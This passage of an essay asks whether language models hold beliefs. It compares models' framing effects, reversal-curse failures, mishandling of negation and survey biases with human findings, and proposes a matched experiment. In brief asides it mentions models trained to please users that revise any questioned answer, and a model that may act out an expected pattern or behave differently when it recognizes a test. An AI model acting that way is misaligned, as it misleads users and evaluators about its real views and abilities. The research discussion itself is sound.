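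Wording can also change what people choose. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Seventy-two percent chose the sure option. When the researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the sure option, 22% chose it.

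These are large effects, but they concern attitudes and choices. Someone can understand from either description that 200 people will live and 400 will die, and still feel differently about the gamble. The models that Faghih and colleagues tested sometimes got a sum right under one wording and wrong under another, which people who can do school arithmetic seldom do when the rewording is clear. The question about Moses and the Ark is a closer human parallel because it produces a factual error, but it does so by substituting a wrong name, which a fair paraphrase wouldn't do.

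### Whether the same changes disturb both

Models' choices also depend on whether outcomes are described as gains or losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave similar problems to six models that answer without reasoning first. When the models were given no further information, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Among 198 students, the difference was 19 points for decisions made after reading little or nothing more. Chandramouli and Gernand don't directly compare the size of the effect in models and students, because the students saw each topic in only one wording, always in the same order, and chose for themselves how much to read. In the models, paraphrases that kept the gain or loss wording also changed the size of the effect, by up to 50 points in one case.

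Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) made a better-matched comparison in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, giving 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Conversational models were highly sensitive to the order of the gambles and to whether the researchers described outcomes as gains or losses. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were not, and people were closer to these models than to the conversational ones.

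Ge and colleagues sometimes showed a gamble's past results, such as fifteen payments of $100 and five of nothing, instead of stating the probabilities. People then came closer to choosing the gamble with the best average payoff, while the leading models moved further from it. The correlation between a leading model's choices and people's was never above 0.42. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably exaggerated how far people depart from the best average payoff.

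Surveys allow a similar comparison, because researchers know many ways a question can bias people's answers. For instance, people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Hasan and colleagues describe an early test by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), who gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions. The models generally didn't reproduce the human biases. Changes that shift people's answers sometimes shifted the models' answers the other way, and typing errors affected the models' answers but don't affect people's. Training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the changes that bias people and more sensitive to those that don't.

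The models in that study are old, but later work doesn't show that the difference has disappeared. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to answer "no" in English whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Hasan and colleagues found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", including current models that reason before answering. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, simulated more than 167,000 interviews with questions from the World Values Survey, varying the wording and the answer options in ten ways. They describe the biases of their nine models as human-like, but a model can share some human biases without sharing the tendency to agree.

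Another difference is that a method for finding out what people think, despite their misleading answers, may not work on models. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked about 500 people per task, and eleven models, to judge imaginary people who differed in several ways at once. This makes it less obvious what the researchers are studying, so people are less likely to give the answer they think sounds best. In one task, people's strongest bias was against the unemployed. Most models shared it, but a Llama model rated unemployed people most favourably. Weeber and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reduce models' trained tendency to give socially acceptable answers.

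### Word pairs and alphabets

A defender of the view that models have beliefs might compare the reversal curse to the difficulty of saying the alphabet backwards. Most people can recite the alphabet forwards without thinking, and we say they know it even though they may have to start at L and work forwards to find the letter before P.

But a fact about two people is more like a pair than a long list, and people are good at reversing pairs. In Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), 15 students studied lists of 12 word pairs, such as "journey–worship", reading each pair aloud from left to right. They recalled the second word 56.9% of the time when given the first, and the first word 56.5% of the time when given the second.

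Equal averages don't show that each pair formed a single memory. A student could have two unrelated links, each equally strong on average, and succeed with some pairs in one direction and with others in the reverse. Kahana therefore tested each pair twice and measured how closely the results agreed, using a statistic called Yule's Q:

Q = (both × neither − first only × second only) ÷ (both × neither + first only × second only)

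The terms are the numbers of pairs that a student recalled on both tests, on neither, or on only one. Suppose a student recalls 50 of 100 pairs on both tests, 36 on neither, 7 on the first only and 7 on the second only. Then Q is 1,751 ÷ 1,849, or about 0.95. Q would be zero if the two results were unrelated.

Some agreement between the two tests is inevitable, because students study some pairs more carefully than others and the first test gives them practice for the second. So Kahana also tested some pairs twice in the same direction. Averaged across students, Q was 0.88 for these pairs and 0.91 for pairs tested in opposite directions. Forward recall predicted backward recall as well as it predicted a second forward test, as we should expect if recall in both directions depends on one association.

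GPT-3, by contrast, almost always recalled invented names when tested in the order used in training, and almost never in the reverse order. But the students knew they might have to recall pairs in either direction, whereas a model's training rewards it only for predicting what comes next.

Some older experiments were more like this training. People repeatedly saw the first word of a pair and had to produce the second before it appeared. They then tended to do better forwards than backwards. Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that this practice makes the second word easier to produce in general, without making the association itself one-way. Nancy Waugh gave people fifteen rounds of forward practice and then switched direction. Their responses slowed to nearly their starting speed. She suggested that the memory might be symmetrical while the skill of using it had become one-way.

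Human recall is therefore sometimes directional, for a reason that resembles the explanation of the reversal curse. But according to Kahana, where researchers found a difference between the two directions in recall of pairs, it was typically less than 10%. The difference is much larger in a model that can recall a fact perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other.

People also show clearer asymmetries with longer lists. After recalling one word from a list, they are about twice as likely to say the word that followed it as the one that preceded it. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found a forward advantage even with lists of three words. Even pairs may not always be symmetric. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don’t serve “cheese and macaroni”* describes work by Popov and colleagues (2019), which suggests that when two words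 are related in meaning, people remember separate forward and backward connections and can strengthen either one. Human belief is thus compatible with two stored links, but we still need to explain why training the model on one direction does not strengthen the other at all.

### How people respond to "not"

Human brains can also respond as if "not" were absent. In 1983 Ira Fischler and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain while people read sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the brain produces a negative voltage called the N400, which is usually larger when the word fits badly with what came before it. "Tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird" whether or not the sentence contained "not", so the response to the true sentence "A robin is not a tree" looked like the response to a false one.

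The readers also had to judge whether each sentence was true, and they could, so this result doesn't mean they thought robins were trees. The N400 reflected an early stage of reading, in which the association between "robin" and "bird" mattered more than the truth of the sentence.

The sentences were also odd, since there is rarely any reason to say that a robin is not a tree. Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg (2008) tried more natural negations, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous". With these, words that made a sentence false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, with or without "not". When the negation served no obvious purpose, the effect of truth disappeared again.

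This somewhat supports the suspicion that odd questions, such as what is *not* the capital of Spain, make models look worse than they are. But the human and model studies measured different things. Fischler and colleagues found an early response that ignored "not" and a later judgment that accounted for it, whereas the models gave the wrong *final* answer. In the models that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, the order was nearly reversed, because middle layers represented the negated phrase and later layers worked against it. We can't equate a model's layers with the time course of reading, but the comparison gives no reason to think the two failures have the same cause.

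### Habits that conflict with belief

David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they said they disliked it. When they had to eat with their non-dominant hand, which interrupted the habit, they ate less of the stale popcorn. Eating it out of habit does not show that they had no opinion of it at the time.

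A model's statements can also differ from its other behaviour. Weeber and colleagues cite work by Valentin Hofmann and others, who found that models showed little racial prejudice when a prompt mentioned race explicitly but substantial bias when it only suggested race through African American English. Some older models also bet against the confidence they had just stated. In the popcorn experiment, however, researchers could identify the habit independently and interrupt it. A defender who blames a model's behaviour on a trained habit would have to do the same.

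### Noticing a contradiction and repairing it

When David Lewis noticed that his beliefs about the directions of the street and the railway in Princeton couldn't all be true, he changed them to fit together, deciding that both ran roughly northeast–southwest. That is good evidence that he had been relying on those beliefs.

An apparent contradiction may also disappear when people explain themselves. In a study described by the website Clearer Thinking, most people seemed to reject the principle that we are obliged to do only what we can do. When the philosopher Kyle Thompson asked people to explain their answers, he found that about 90% accepted the principle but had interpreted the questions differently from the researchers. A model can also explain its answers, but its explanations are weaker evidence if they are often wrong about what determined its choices, as Freedman and Toni found.

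People don't always resolve a contradiction they notice. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that many people who saw both versions of the disease problem still wanted to avoid risk in one and gamble in the other, even after rereading them. The conflict bothered these people, who wanted their answers to be consistent but found this hard to achieve.

A model can often correct itself when someone puts its conflicting answers side by side. This alone doesn't show that the model recognized a conflict, because a model trained to please users may revise any answer they question. Researchers could test for recognition by sometimes claiming that two compatible answers contradict each other. A model that recognized contradictions would revise answers that really conflict and reject the false claims.

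The repair should also last. Lewis didn't have to rediscover his mistake every time he took the train. A model with no record of the correction may make the same mistake in its next conversation. A person with severe amnesia may do the same and still have beliefs, so lasting repair isn't necessary for belief. But in most people lasting repair is useful evidence of belief, and a model with no memory between conversations can't provide that evidence.

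### Effort, memory and familiar text

We often excuse people for mistakes they make when tired, distracted or short of time. A model doesn't get tired, so someone defending the view that models have beliefs can't use that excuse. Some of a model's most human-looking mistakes may also come from text about human mistakes. Chandramouli and Gernand gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o extra information, and most of the framing effect that remained came from one topic, a disease outbreak that resembles Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem. Without that topic, the remaining difference was at most three points. The models may have been responding to a familiar problem, or to the explicit mention of deaths.

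*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found a clearer sign of this in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its framing effect almost vanished when the prompt didn't identify the experiment. When the prompt did identify it, the effect was larger for unfamiliar content than for the classic problem, so the model wasn't just repeating a memorized answer. It may have learned that people in framing experiments are expected to choose differently depending on the wording, and acted that out. The evidence comes from a single pair of scenarios for each kind of content, and the model may also have behaved differently because it recognized a test. But if it was acting out the human pattern, its resemblance to people is weak evidence of how it makes its own choices.

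The contrast between effort and text statistics isn't absolute, though. People say "two" when asked about Moses partly because they have heard the story so often, and habits also come from repetition. Models have something comparable to effort. GPT-5's extra trouble with reversed questions about real facts mostly disappeared when it could reason first, as we would expect of a recall problem, whatever its cause.

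### How much the argument from parity proves

The argument defeats the view that a single change of answer, a failure to reverse a fact or a mishandled "not" rules out belief. If any of these did, most people would lack many beliefs that we are sure they have. A sceptic could accept that, and one commenter on Jessica's post suggested that perhaps humans don't have beliefs either. But then inconsistency would no longer distinguish people from models.

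We have other evidence about people's beliefs, which the argument doesn't supply for models. In the earlier example with invented figures, one failure lowered our confidence that a model had a belief from 50% to 25%. If we were 99% confident that a person had the belief, because we had watched her act on it for years, the same rule of inference implies that the same failure should lower our confidence only to about 97%.

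Much of that evidence comes from how people act and what they perceive over time. A woman who believes that the shop closes at five looks surprised when she finds it shut at four, and changes her plans the following week. A chatbot that only answers questions does neither, though Shanahan noted that this difference shrinks in systems that take in images, search the web or run code. To use such evidence for a given belief, we would have to see the model rely on the belief during a long task and revise it when the model observed something that conflicted with it.

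This difference matters less for trivia. Hardly anyone has ever acted on the belief that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so we have little evidence that a person believes it besides her answers. But we have plenty of evidence that she has beliefs in general. If we had already accepted that a model has beliefs, consistency with the human case would be a strong reason not to deny that it has this one because of a single failure. We can't simply carry that assumption over from humans, though, while we are still asking whether the model has any beliefs.

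Even if models are inconsistent in the same way as humans, that may not justify ascribing *full* belief to them either. If a model is like Ana, who set off for the pool on the day it was closed, Schwitzgebel would say it is in between believing and not believing.

### A matched experiment

Researchers could compare people and models more fairly by teaching both the same invented facts. People could learn half of the facts by reading and half by repeatedly predicting the second name in each fact from the first, which is closer to how a model is trained. The researchers would fine-tune the models on the same sentences until they recalled the facts as accurately as the people did. Both groups would then answer reworded and reversed questions, judge natural and odd negations, and make decisions that depend on the facts. The tests should also include typing errors and changes in the order of the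 options, to help show whether the same things disturb both groups.

Researchers comparing people with models would need to put each version of a question to a separate group of people, as Rugg did, or wait long enough between versions for people to forget their first answer. Otherwise people could stay consistent by remembering what they said, which a model in a fresh conversation can't do. The researchers should also test some people under time pressure and some models without reasoning, to find out whether extra time corrects the same mistakes in both.

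The researchers should compare the results fact by fact, as Kahana compared his word pairs. A group of people and a model might both fail on 20% of reversed questions for different reasons. If they failed on the same facts, and practice in the reverse direction helped both in the same way, the human comparison would give us some evidence about the cause. The researchers should also point out real and false contradictions to both groups and test them again a week later, giving some of the models a record of the first session. If a model with that record kept its corrections of the real contradictions and relied on them in new decisions, we would have some of the evidence of belief that we ordinarily have only for people.
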